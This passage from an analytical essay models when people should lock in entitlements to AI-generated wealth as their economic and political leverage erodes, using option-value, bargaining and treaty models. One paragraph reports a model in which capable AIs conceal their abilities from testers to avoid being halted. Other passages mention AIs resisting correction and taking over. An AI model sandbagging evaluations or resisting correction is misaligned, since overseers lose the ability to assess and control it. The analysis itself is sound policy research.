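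Congo has also suffered wars, so minerals alone cannot explain its poverty. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. The contrast supports acting early more than it supports the worry about incentives, because Norwegians already had the institutions to claim the oil money when it arrived.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that human leverage will fall steadily, because a shortage of electricity or a political crisis could halt progress for years and people would keep their leverage for longer. Anyone setting a date for fixing entitlements should allow for such interruptions without relying on them.

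### Comparative advantage and cheap human needs

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. By the principle of comparative advantage, it is then more productive to leave some work to people and use AI where its advantage over them is greatest.

In an invented example, an hour of computing earns 600 in medical research, and the same computer could do a clerk's hour of work in one minute. Hiring the clerk frees a minute of computing worth 10, so an employer would pay her up to 10 an hour. If a better computer does her work in six seconds and computing still earns 600 an hour, her hour is worth only 1. She still has a comparative advantage and could still find a job, but she might not be able to live on the pay. Barnett makes the same point in general terms. Mohseni reports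 that Smith himself allows an exception if people can turn energy into computing, because it could then be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI. In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1, but people need it to be below 1 − x_h.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument, based on the work that machines do badly. In its example, American farmers get about 10 cents for a pound of corn, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Harvesting machines have made corn cheap, so most of the money goes to steps that still take a lot of labour, such as transport and retailing. If AI made most other work nearly free, the workers who did the rest could receive a larger share of income than today. They would also have more leverage, since little could reach a customer without them. The essay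 concedes that this stops once machines can do everything, but considers that far off. Its argument gives the human side a reason to look at which tasks remain as well as how many.

Barnett has also argued, in an essay of 2024 that Mohseni answers, that people may not need leverage at all. Human needs are cheap compared with the output of a vast AI economy, and an AI that no longer depends on people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni's formula shows when this works. Once θ is 1, and if humans can do no damage, they keep their old standard only if α is greater than

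κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources. With κ at 10 and x_h at 0.2, this is 0.76. If κ rises to 1,000 and x_h stays the same, it is 0.997, so the AI has to care about almost nothing except people. But if human productivity also rises a hundredfold, x_h falls to 0.002 and the requirement goes back to 0.76. The exact figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, but the comparison supports Barnett on one point: cheap needs can stop the requirement from rising.

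They can't reduce it to nothing, because a wholly indifferent AI that can always use more resources loses something with every unit it leaves to people. Mohseni adds that people may want to keep the power to correct AI as well as a comfortable income, and an AI may resist correction even when providing that income would take few of its resources.

### Why political leverage may rise first

Most of these arguments concern leverage that people lose as they become less useful. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) points out that Americans have barely begun to use their political power over AI. Writing in May 2026, Hall found anxiety but no backlash. In an April Fox News poll, at most 1% of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. State legislators had proposed many bills about AI and work, but most dealt with matters such as employee surveillance and automated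 hiring.

Hall predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI, though he calls the threshold arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that each added point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise could decide a close election. The effect could reach far beyond the unemployed, because people also judge the economy by what happens to their friends and neighbours. But the estimates come from periods when unemployment usually rose as growth slowed, so nobody knows how voters would react to losing jobs during a boom.

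The trigger might also never come. Hall reports a survey in which economists expected unemployment of about 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. But political demands have already grown since he wrote. In May he saw no sign that Sanders would soon propose a viable policy of this kind, and in June Sanders announced his bill for public ownership. The bill is a long way from becoming law, but it goes much further than any of the state bills Hall had collected.

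An older episode gives some support to the idea that displaced workers can gain power by causing trouble. AI Frontiers describes how English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work. The unrest added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832, but that law gave political power to the middle class. The labourers' leverage mostly benefited other people, and the same could happen to any group that can disrupt an economy but has no part in the negotiations.

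Leverage may therefore rise before it falls. Job losses could make people more willing to act together while the economy still needs many of them. Later, it might need so few that a strike or boycott would achieve little. This would be a reason not to accept the first offer, but waiting for the peak would be risky because it may be short and hard to recognise until it has passed.

### What to measure

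Figures from 2026 show that AI is spreading, but they are poor evidence about dependence. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both of August 2026. But a firm that uses AI to draft letters counts the same as one that has closed a department because of it. AI Frontiers cites Block, which said in February that it would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. One company's decision is weak evidence about the whole economy, though, and managers may attribute cuts to AI that they made for other reasons.

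Evidence on young workers is mixed. Hall saw at most a slight worsening for recent graduates and noted that their unemployment rate overtook that of all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. This gap may be an early sign of falling leverage among people entering office work, but it does not show that employers can manage without experienced staff.

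AI companies also publish figures about their own research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). If these figures are right, AI developers are quickly losing leverage within their own companies. The figures do not cover the people who run power stations or make chips.

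Capability, which most AI tests measure, is an even worse guide because it does not appear in the condition θ < 1 − x_h. If an AI becomes ten times as capable and θ stays the same, its output rises tenfold both with and without human help, so it still loses the same fraction when people leave. A system that proves new theorems may still need people to repair a broken cooling pump. Unremarkable robots that could repair the pumps and run the chip factories would do far more to end that dependence than the ability to prove theorems. Capability matters indirectly, by making such robots easier to build and by reducing the damage that humans can do relative to output.

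Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power. A government could start by asking the operators of data centres and power stations every year how long their sites could keep running if all their staff stayed at home.

Even a good measure of θ would leave a wide range of dates for when exchange stops protecting people. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.3 today and rises by 0.05 a year. If x_h is 0.2 and people have no ability to do damage, exchange could protect them until θ reaches 0.8, ten years from now. If the counterparty's growing bargaining power halved that limit to 0.4, roughly as it does on Mohseni's path, they would have two years.

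## Setting the date when leverage erodes while knowledge grows

In the worked case, full learning makes waiting worth 20 more than fixing design A now, if delay causes no losses. But as its leverage falls, the human side may get poorer terms later, or find that the counterparty no longer bargains at all. The rules below for this case weigh both losses against the gain from learning. They are illustrations based on the case's invented numbers, not results from the literature.

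### Weighing the gain against the losses

Let d be the share of the entitlement's value that people lose because their leverage is weaker when they finally bargain. Let h be the chance that the bargaining window closes before they have secured anything. If they will learn for certain which design suits, waiting is worth

100(1 − d)(1 − h).

Fixing A now is worth 80, so waiting is better only if (1 − d)(1 − h) is greater than 0.8. If later terms would be as good as today's, the human side can accept up to a 20% chance of ending with nothing. If delay would reduce their value by a tenth, it can accept about an 11% chance. If delay would reduce their value by a fifth, it can't accept any risk, because the poorer terms cancel the whole gain from learning.

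Imperfect knowledge reduces how long it is worth waiting. If a signal is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 90 before losses, so 90 replaces 100 in the formula.

| Share of value lost through delay (d) | Highest acceptable h with full learning | Highest acceptable h with an 80% signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 6% | fix now |
| 0.2 | 0% | fix now |

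The bargaining example in the first section gives an idea of how large d could be. The human side's total fell by a quarter, from 30 to 22.5, when the counterparty learned to produce more alone. Mohseni expects the same problem with any device that would commit an AI to future terms. People and the AI would have to bargain over the device too, so one built later will reflect the AI's greater power at that time.

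The formula may be too pessimistic in giving a missed window a value of zero. If the counterparty would still give people 50 out of goodwill and d is zero, waiting is worth 100(1 − h) + 50h, and the human side can accept a 40% chance of missing the window. So how long to wait depends partly on how much people trust the counterparty to be generous when it no longer has to be. The formula also assumes that the counterparty is as likely to honour an agreement signed today as one signed later.

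### Valuable learning that does not justify waiting

Fixing entitlements now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive, and a proportional loss from delay also reduces that value. If the window is certain to stay open (h = 0) but delay reduces the payoff by a quarter (d = 0.25), waiting is worth 75 with learning and 60 without, so the quasi-option value falls from 20 to 15. Fixing A today still yields 80, so it is better than waiting.

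An example in Traeger has the same structure. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so investing today yields an average profit of 1. An investor who waits will learn the result and invest only if it is good, making a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But if a unit of money next period is worth 0.6 today, waiting is worth only 0.9, of which 0.3 is the quasi-option value. She should therefore invest today, even though she will lose her money half the time. Waiting is better only if a unit of money next period is worth more than two thirds of a unit today.

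### Finding the date

People do not have to choose between signing today and signing after one fixed delay, since they could sign in any month. Suppose the value of what they can obtain falls at a yearly rate δ, so that after t years it is e^(−δt) of what it was. (The investment model used the same letter for the payout rate, which also measures what a year's delay costs.) Let M be the expected loss from choosing the wrong design, as a share of the best result. In the worked case, M is 0.2 today, because the human side has a 40% chance of losing half. If learning shrinks this loss at a yearly rate λ, signing after t years is worth

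100e^(−δt)(1 − Me^(−λt)).

Write m for the expected loss that remains at time t. By waiting slightly longer, people reduce m at the rate λm, but they also lose a share δ of everything they still expect to get, which is 1 − m. They should sign when the two are equal:

λm = δ(1 − m), or m = δ/(λ + δ).

People should fix the terms when M falls to δ/(λ + δ), or immediately if M is already that low.

If λ is 0.5, the expected loss falls from 0.2 to about 0.12 after one year and 0.07 after two. With this λ, the human side should fix A at once if δ is at least 0.125. If δ is 0.05, it should wait 1.6 years, until the expected loss has fallen to about 0.09. Signing then is worth about 84, so waiting gains only 4 of the 20 that complete learning without any loss of leverage would have brought.

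A constant yearly risk that the window will close has the same effect as faster erosion, so the human side can add it to δ. With δ at 0.05, a closing risk of 5% a year shortens the best wait from 1.6 years to about four months, and waiting that long gains less than half a unit over signing today. If delay also postpones the payments, the human side should add its discount rate to δ too.

The best m depends only on the ratio of λ to δ, so slowing AI down helps with this decision only if it slows the loss of leverage more than it slows learning. Suppose a government slows the spread of AI so that human leverage falls half as fast. If people learn about the new economy mainly by watching AI spread, they may also learn half as fast. They would then wait 3.2 years instead of 1.6 and sign for the same 84. If learning continued at its old pace, they would wait 2.9 years and get about 89.

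The formula assumes that people learn steadily, but a single report can leave them less sure. If new evidence lowered the probability of A from 60% to 50%, the expected loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.25, which would strengthen the case for waiting. The human side should therefore recalculate the date as evidence comes in.

### If leverage rises before it falls

Political anger about job losses could strengthen people's position for a while. During that time, people who are still learning gain both knowledge and leverage by waiting, so they have no reason to sign before their leverage peaks, unless they might lose the chance to sign at all. Whether they should wait beyond the peak depends on how steeply their leverage then declines.

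Suppose leverage grows by 5% a year for two years and then falls by 20% a year, with λ still at 0.5. The table gives the value of signing at each date. This value can exceed 100 because people with more leverage can get better terms than today's.

| Years from now | Value of signing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 92 |
| 2 (the peak) | 102 |
| 3 | 86 |
| 4 | 72 |

The human side loses 10 by signing a year before the peak and 16 by signing a year after it. Since the peak is hard to recognise in time, it may do better to aim for a date slightly before its best guess. But if leverage fell by only 2% a year after the peak, waiting another 1.3 years to learn more would be better.

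At the start, the human side gains 5% a year from growing leverage and 12.5% from learning while it waits. If the yearly risk of losing the chance to sign is above 17.5%, that risk outweighs both gains combined, and the human side should sign at once even though its position is improving.

### A window that may close without warning

The calculations so far concern which design to choose. The investment model is better suited to judging whether an offer is worth what people must give up for it. McDonald and Siegel describe an innovator without patent protection who waits to launch a product while a competitor may bring out a cheaper or more advanced version. The innovator can account for that risk by adding its yearly probability to the discount rate.

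In the earlier example, where value had to reach twice the cost, a closing hazard of 20% a year raises the discount rate from 0.04 to 0.24 and leaves everything else the same. The equation for β becomes

0.02β(β − 1) = 0.24,

which makes β equal to 4. The required ratio of value to cost, β/(β − 1), falls from 2 to 1.33. If value now equals cost, the right to wait is worth only about 11% of the cost, down from 25%.

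The ratio of value to cost needed to justify signing never falls below 1, however likely the window is to close, and at a hazard of 50% a year it is still 1.2. An investor who signs when value is below cost is certain to lose money, so she should let the opportunity lapse. The human side should likewise refuse a dividend worth 80 if it has to give up something worth 100, even if it will never get another offer. But it should be realistic about the value of what it gives up. A right to strike that will be useless in five years is worth only what people could gain from it before then.

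Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that irreversibility matters less when the investor has less time to delay or when delay costs more, as in a market with room for only one firm. In his numerical example, a factory is worth 300 if the firm builds it today and 386 if the firm can first wait a year for news about prices. If a competitor might take the market during that year, the value of waiting is 386 multiplied by the probability that the market stays open. The firm should therefore build today if the risk of losing the market is above about 22%, which is close to the 20% that the human side can accept in the worked case.

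Some opportunities to negotiate end on a known date, such as the last day of a treaty conference. McDonald and Siegel note that on the final day, the threshold for investing equals the cost of the investment, because the investor can no longer wait. A negotiator with a known deadline can therefore demand more at first and accept less towards the end. If the risk of losing the opportunity is constant instead, she has no reason to lower her threshold as time passes.

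McDonald and Siegel's method assumes that the chance of the opportunity closing is unrelated to the value of the investment. That is doubtful for entitlements, because better AI makes the claim more valuable and people less necessary. The opportunity may be most likely to close just when the claim is becoming most valuable, so people using a threshold based on an average hazard would wait too long.

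### Competing with other claimants

Competitors can also take the opportunity first. If several countries want a stake in the same AI companies, and the first to sign gets the best terms, each has a reason to sign before the others.

*Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) models such a race between two identical investors. Each can pay a fixed cost for a project whose income fluctuates at random. The first to invest earns the full income until the second joins. Both then earn less than the full income, and the second may earn less than the first. A lone investor would wait for the best moment, but neither of these two can, because the other would gain by investing just before that moment. Each is therefore willing to invest earlier and earlier, until going first is worth no more than going second.

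In one of their examples, the leader keeps three quarters of the full income after the other investor joins, and the follower gets half. With a volatility of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, the leader invests under their formula when the project's value to a sole investor is about 1.14 times the cost, while an investor without a rival would wait for 1.86 times. The gap widens as volatility increases, because the lone investor's threshold rises without limit while the leader's never exceeds four times the cost.

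Greater uncertainty can even make the leader invest sooner, if it adds more to the value of going first than to the value of going second. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (2003), Mason and Weeds argued that this happens at plausible values and could matter in practice. They were more cautious in the 2009 paper, where it happens only if the leader benefits when the follower joins, as a shopkeeper might if a second shop brought more customers to the street. The effect is also small, since the leader's threshold did not fall far below the point where value equals cost at any of the values they tried. The finding that rivalry limits the wait is more robust, and it applies even when the second investor takes income away from the first.

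Mason and Weeds show that if investing together is profitable enough compared with going first, rivals may both wait and then invest at the same time instead of racing. This leaves both better off than racing would, but a race is still possible, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose two countries face the worked case and can each sign now or wait for full learning. If only one signs today, it gets 80, and the one that waits gets 60 because the best assets are gone. If both sign today they get 72 each, and if both wait and sign together they get 90 each. Each country does better to wait unless it thinks the other is more than about 45% likely to sign today. An agreement to bargain jointly could leave each 18 better off than if both signed today. It would also protect their leverage, since separate claimants can undercut one another.

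### When the lesson comes with the loss

The event from which people learn the most about the coming economy may also end their leverage. If robots could run power stations and chip factories without human help, people would see which resources were scarce and who received the profits, but the party they were bargaining with would need them much less.

The formula 100(1 − d)(1 − h) gives the wrong answer here because it assumes that people who can still sign will have learned which design suits. Suppose h is 10% and d is zero. Under the formula, waiting is worth 90, more than the 80 from committing now. But if people learn which design suits only through the event that closes the window, they learn it too late to use it. In the other 90% of cases they have learned nothing and fix A on today's odds, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

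People may be able to learn in time from places that automate early. If one industry or country stops depending on workers years before the rest, people elsewhere can see where the profits went while they still have leverage. The comparison may mislead, since a design that would have suited a small country with one large AI company may not suit a continent. But imperfect evidence is more useful to people who still have leverage than certainty would be after they have lost it.

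Tests of AI capability are a less promising source, because capable AIs may hide what they can do to avoid being halted. In Mohseni's model, they hide it if capable AIs are not too common and hiding reduces their payoff by a small enough amount. If continuing is worth 100 to an AI and testers would detect the concealment 70% of the time, the AI gains from hiding whenever hiding itself reduces its payoff by less than 30. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt AI on capability alone. A plan to demand an entitlement as soon as tests reach a certain score has the same weakness, because the counterparty would want the score to stay low. The human side could instead tie its date to how much AI systems still depend on people.

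Losses can also begin before anyone sees them. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a society that learns by pushing some quantity to untried levels. A new level may trigger a catastrophe that appears only after a random delay, so past steps may already have triggered one. The best policy depends on how likely that is. In the model, which applies to problems such as pandemics and climate change, a society may do best to stop experimenting for a time and resume later.

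The loss of leverage could follow the same course. A company might already own machines that can replace its staff but not use them until there is a dispute. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that past automation has already made them certain to lose their leverage, and that if it has, the loss has an even chance of becoming visible in any given year. After a quiet year without further automation, the chance of a hidden loss falls to 11%, and after two quiet years to 6%. If automation continues during those years, it may cause new losses, so quiet years are much less reassuring. The human side's estimate of h should include losses that have already begun.

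### How wrong estimates change the answer

In the formula with d and h, errors in the two figures matter about equally. If d is 0.1, each percentage point added to h reduces the value of waiting by 0.9. Waiting is worth 85.5 if h is 5% and 72 if h is 20%, so a moderate disagreement between advisers about h reverses the decision. If the human side finds both estimates equally credible, it can use their average, 12.5%. Waiting is then worth just under 79, so the human side should fix A now.

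Errors about the speed of learning are harder to predict. The table gives the best wait in years for different values of λ and δ when M is 0.2.

| Yearly loss of leverage (δ) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Faster learning lengthens the best wait when learning is slow compared with the loss of leverage, because it makes waiting worthwhile, but shortens it when people already have good reason to wait, because they can finish sooner. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if λ is more than four times δ. Someone who overestimates λ may therefore wait for knowledge that hardly improves. With δ at 0.05, a person who expects λ to be 0.5 will wait 1.6 years, but if λ is really 0.1, the agreement will then be worth only about 77.

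Underestimating δ can do more harm than overestimating it. If the human side believes δ is 0.05 and waits 1.6 years, but it is really 0.2, the agreement will be worth about 66 instead of the 80 available at the start. Signing at once when δ is really 0.05 loses only 4. In the worked case, the human side can lose at most 20 by fixing too early and as much as 80 by waiting too long. This favours acting early when the estimates are poor, unless the larger loss is sufficiently unlikely.

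The human side can also correct some mistakes while it waits. If it notices after six months that δ is 0.2 and signs immediately, it still gets about 76. This is one reason to measure dependence on human work every year. Measurement helps less with h, because a human side that has underestimated the risk of closure may find out only when the counterparty has stopped bargaining.

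## Agreements that are possible only before the winners are known

The case for acting early has so far rested on falling human leverage. Even if leverage never changed, there would still be a reason to act early, because people insure one another against a loss only while they do not know who will suffer it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this idea to the United States and China. If both are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they could in principle make a binding agreement now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever wins. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once the race is over, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

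The paper describes a similar problem within countries. Today almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and it will be too late to restrain them.

### A model of two powers

Forethought calculates what two such powers could gain from a deal. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will keep 1. Both powers agree that the leader, the one more likely to win, has probability q of winning. Both also value resources logarithmically, as Bob did in the first section, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0.

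Without a deal, the leader's expected utility is 4q. A guaranteed 10^(4q) units would give it the same utility, so it prefers any deal that brings it more than that. The other power's expected utility is 4(1 − q), and it prefers any deal that brings it more than 10^(4(1−q)) units. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units once each power has its minimum:

S(q) = 10,000 − 10^(4q) − 10^(4(1−q)).

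| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other power's minimum | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

At even odds, each power would accept as little as 1% of the resources to avoid the gamble. Both would accept an equal split until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. Beyond that point they can still make a deal, but only one that favours the leader.

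### Why the surplus is expected to shrink

The powers will revise q as news arrives, but they cannot expect to revise it in a particular direction. If they expected it to rise next month, they would already have raised it. Today's q is therefore the average of the values it may take next month, which makes q a martingale.

The surplus falls faster and faster as the odds move away from even, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4q) + 10^(4(1−q))), is always negative. A move away from even odds therefore reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them would add.

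Suppose the leader's chance is 0.8, which makes the surplus 8,409. A weapons test next month will change that chance to 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The surplus would rise by 944 at 0.7 and fall by 2,392 at 0.9, so after the test it would average 7,685, 724 less than today.

Forethought shows that the power that is behind has more to gain from signing early than from waiting for better odds, provided the powers would divide the surplus in the same way at either date. If they divide it equally today, the leader gets 5,789 units and the other power gets 4,211. If they wait for the test, the leader will get either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148, and the other power's average falls to 3,852. The test result will either lower the leader's minimum from 1,585 to 631 or raise it to 3,981. The other power's minimum stays below 16 either way, so better odds hardly strengthen its position.

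The leader may therefore want to hold out, but the other power can offer it enough to sign. Because the leader dislikes risk, it values waiting for the test only as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units. The other power values waiting at 3,759. These figures add up to 9,850, less than the 10,000 units a deal today could divide, so both would be better off with a deal that gave the leader 6,150 and the other power 3,850.

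However, the fall in the surplus overstates the loss from a short delay. The average surplus drops by 724, but the two powers together would give up only about 150 units to avoid waiting, because they can still make a deal after the test. If they waited until one of them had won, they would lose the whole 8,409.

### What the result depends on

If neither side is risk-averse, the surplus disappears. A leader that valued every unit equally would demand about 10,000q units, and a rival that did the same would demand the rest. If only one side is indifferent to risk, it can still sell insurance to the other. In Forethought's example, Bob and Annie each get 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, and only Annie is indifferent to risk. Bob promises her 30 units in a boom, and she promises him 8 otherwise. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18, which he values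 as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6. They would not make this deal once they knew whether the boom had come.

A leader that is indifferent to risk, though, would demand 9,000 units if it had a 90% chance of winning, while a leader with logarithmic utility would accept 3,981. Logarithmic utility is a fairly mild assumption about ordinary people, since it corresponds to 1 on the usual index of risk aversion, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. Governments and companies may be less cautious than the people they affect.

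The powers must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units and no deal could satisfy both. If each put its chance at 90%, each would demand 3,981 units and they could still agree, so the model allows considerable overconfidence.

A bigger difficulty in applying the model to human leverage is that leverage may change predictably. The chance of winning is a forecast of the final result, so a well-informed forecaster cannot expect it to rise or fall. But everyone may expect human leverage to fall, and if they do, their forecasts of the final result already allow for that. The odds will then be lopsided from the start, so insurance would offer little gain. A forecast that people are almost certain to lose their leverage therefore strengthens the earlier argument for haste and weakens this one.

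Finally, the winner must be able to hand over the promised share, and something must make it do so. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

### Citizens who may or may not own AI capital

Many citizens are in a similar position to the two powers. In an invented example, each has a 10% chance of owning AI capital and receiving 1,000 units, and a 90% chance of receiving 10. The average is 109 units, but a person with logarithmic utility would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 16. Everyone would gain from a rule that pooled the results, if pooling did not reduce total output by much.

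People would struggle to arrange this privately. Two friends might agree that whichever of them gets rich from AI will support the other, but Forethought doubts that courts would enforce the promise. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. The friends could deposit money they already have with a third party, but that sum might be tiny compared with a later windfall.

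Private deals would work better if governments auctioned new resources, as they do with radio frequencies, because people could then use their present wealth to buy a share. The deals would work badly if governments handed the resources out or made them impossible to sell. But a legislature, unlike the two friends, can pass a tax and a dividend before anyone knows who will pay the tax.

Even then, citizens would not all have the same prospects. The founder of a leading AI company has far better odds of winning than a bus driver, so the founder will want more in return for agreeing. Forethought therefore describes the parties to early deals as behind a partial "veil of ignorance", a term from a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what their place in it will be.

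Even people who knew nothing about their own prospects could disagree about what to choose. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that they would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility, while John Rawls later argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Suppose one entitlement would leave half the people with 400 and half with 60, and another would give everyone 100. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of 400 or 60 is worth as much as a guaranteed 155, so people following Harsanyi's rule would choose the first entitlement, while those following Rawls's would choose the second because it leaves the worst off with 100 instead of 60.

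In the invented example, 90% of citizens turn out to be losers. Unlike the losing power, they could vote for the same tax and dividend afterwards in a working democracy. Citizens need to act early mainly if the winners could use their wealth to block the vote, or if the entitlement requires more than a simple majority, as a constitutional amendment usually does.

Uncertainty about who will gain can even stop a majority from approving something that would benefit it. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) cites work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on trade reforms that raise total income. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know that a reform will bring them 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 5 and 40 will lose 5, but nobody knows who. Each of those 60 expects to lose about 1.7 on average, so the reform fails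 by 60 votes to 40. If the voters had known in advance how they would fare, it would have passed by 60 to 40.

The trade reform creates a risk for people who are safe without it, whereas an entitlement meant as insurance reduces a risk people already face. But voters might see a plan to replace pensions with shares in AI companies as more like the trade reform, and want to know how they would fare before agreeing to it.

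### News that identifies the winner

In the worked case, the news that people are waiting for could also end the companies' interest in insurance. Suppose people have too little leverage to force an agreement, and AI companies would accept either design only because none of them knows whether it will succeed. If design A turns out to suit, profits will have piled up in a few companies, which will know they have won and no longer have a reason to sign. If design B turns out to suit, the gains will have spread widely and the companies would still sign.

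Let r be the chance that the winners refuse both designs. Waiting for full learning is then worth

0.6 × 100(1 − r) + 0.4 × 100 = 100 − 60r.

Waiting is worth more than the 80 from fixing A now only if r is below one third, and it is worth just 40 if the winners are certain to refuse. The news is completely accurate and human leverage has not changed, but people learn that they want shares only after the companies no longer have a reason to give them any.

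### Humans facing AI companies and AI systems

Companies that insure one another need not include the public. Five AI developers, each with a one in five chance of dominating the industry, might agree to divide the profits among themselves. Two governments could split the world's resources without promising their own citizens anything. Uncertainty makes the parties willing to share with whoever can offer them something in return. The public could offer the companies a share of its own gains if they fail, but it would probably rely more on its leverage, for example by making a share for the public a condition of permission to build data centres.

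The argument is weaker still for a bargain with AI systems acting for themselves. An AI that might be switched off or replaced could have reason to prefer a modest guaranteed share to a small chance of control. But the systems that become powerful may not exist when people negotiate, and they may not honor what earlier systems signed. They may also be indifferent to risk, in which case an AI with a 99% chance of winning would demand 9,900 of the 10,000 units. People would get the remaining 100, which is a tiny share but still far better than 1.

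The law would also have to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that digital minds have no legal rights by default. It says there is a case for letting them own property and make contracts, partly because this would give them alternatives to violence and deception, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over.

### Treaties signed before and after learning

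Economists have similarly studied whether countries should sign a climate treaty before or after they learn how much harm emissions will do. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes two opposing views. One is that countries agree more easily while they are unsure who will gain, because they become less willing to compromise once they know. The other is that they will cooperate only after most of the uncertainty has gone.

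In Kolstad and Ulph's model, each of several identical countries either pollutes or does not. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does damage of c, which is less than 1, to every country, so a country acting alone always pollutes. Treaty members stop polluting only if there are at least 1/c of them, because each then avoids at least as much damage as the benefit it gives up. The treaty ends up with the smallest number of members that meets this condition, because in a larger treaty one member could leave and pollute while the rest still did not.

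Suppose there are ten countries and c is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. If they learn c before signing, five sign when it is 0.2 and two sign when it is 0.5. The total payoff, counting both the gains from polluting and the damage, is −5 in the first case and −32 in the second, an average of −18.5. If they never learn c and use its average, 0.35, three countries sign and the expected total is −17.5. They do better without knowing c because a treaty against severe harm needs fewer members, so fewer countries sign when pollution does the most damage. If they sign first and learn c before choosing their emissions, only two sign, and the expected total falls to −21.

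Unlike the landowner in the two-period model, a country can lose when news arrives, because other countries react to the news too. Kolstad and Ulph therefore find that information can have a negative value. Their paper builds on a 2007 paper by Kolstad, which found that full learning raises the expected number of members, and on work by Ulph that found a lower total payoff.

This example concerns a harm that is the same for everyone. The question of who will win from AI is closer to uncertainty about how gains are distributed, which Kolstad (2003) treats as a separate problem in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Na and Shin (1998) studied this problem with three countries. According to Kolstad and Ulph, all three sign an agreement if none knows its own prospects, but at most two sign if they learn their prospects first.

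Finus and Pintassilgo are less pessimistic about learning. They allow any number of countries, let each choose how much to cut its emissions, and consider payments between treaty members. The table shows, for four or more countries, whether learning before signing gives a higher expected total payoff than never learning.

| What countries are unsure about | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
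| The size of the gains | Yes | Yes |
| Who will gain | No | Only with ten or more countries |
| Both | Only with 29 or more countries | Yes |

Without payments, countries that expect to gain little can stay out. When members differ, they can also save money by making cuts where they cost least, and use the savings to attract others. The model assumes that redistribution costs nothing, which favours learning. In the published version of the paper, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) call the conditions in which ignorance helps "rather the exception than the rule".

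Both pairs of economists assume that countries are indifferent to risk. In a treaty model of this kind, strongly risk-averse countries usually do better if they learn before signing. Risk aversion can therefore favour a late treaty, although it makes an early deal between two powers worthwhile.

These results are most relevant to an entitlement that several countries would fund by taxing AI profits. A country that stayed out could attract AI companies, much as a country outside a climate treaty benefits from other countries' cuts. Governments should sign early if they already know roughly how large the profits will be but not where they will arise, and will not compensate one another. They have less reason to hurry if they also disagree about the total and can compensate members that do badly. The deal between two powers is different because neither can benefit from it without signing.

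### Binding people too soon

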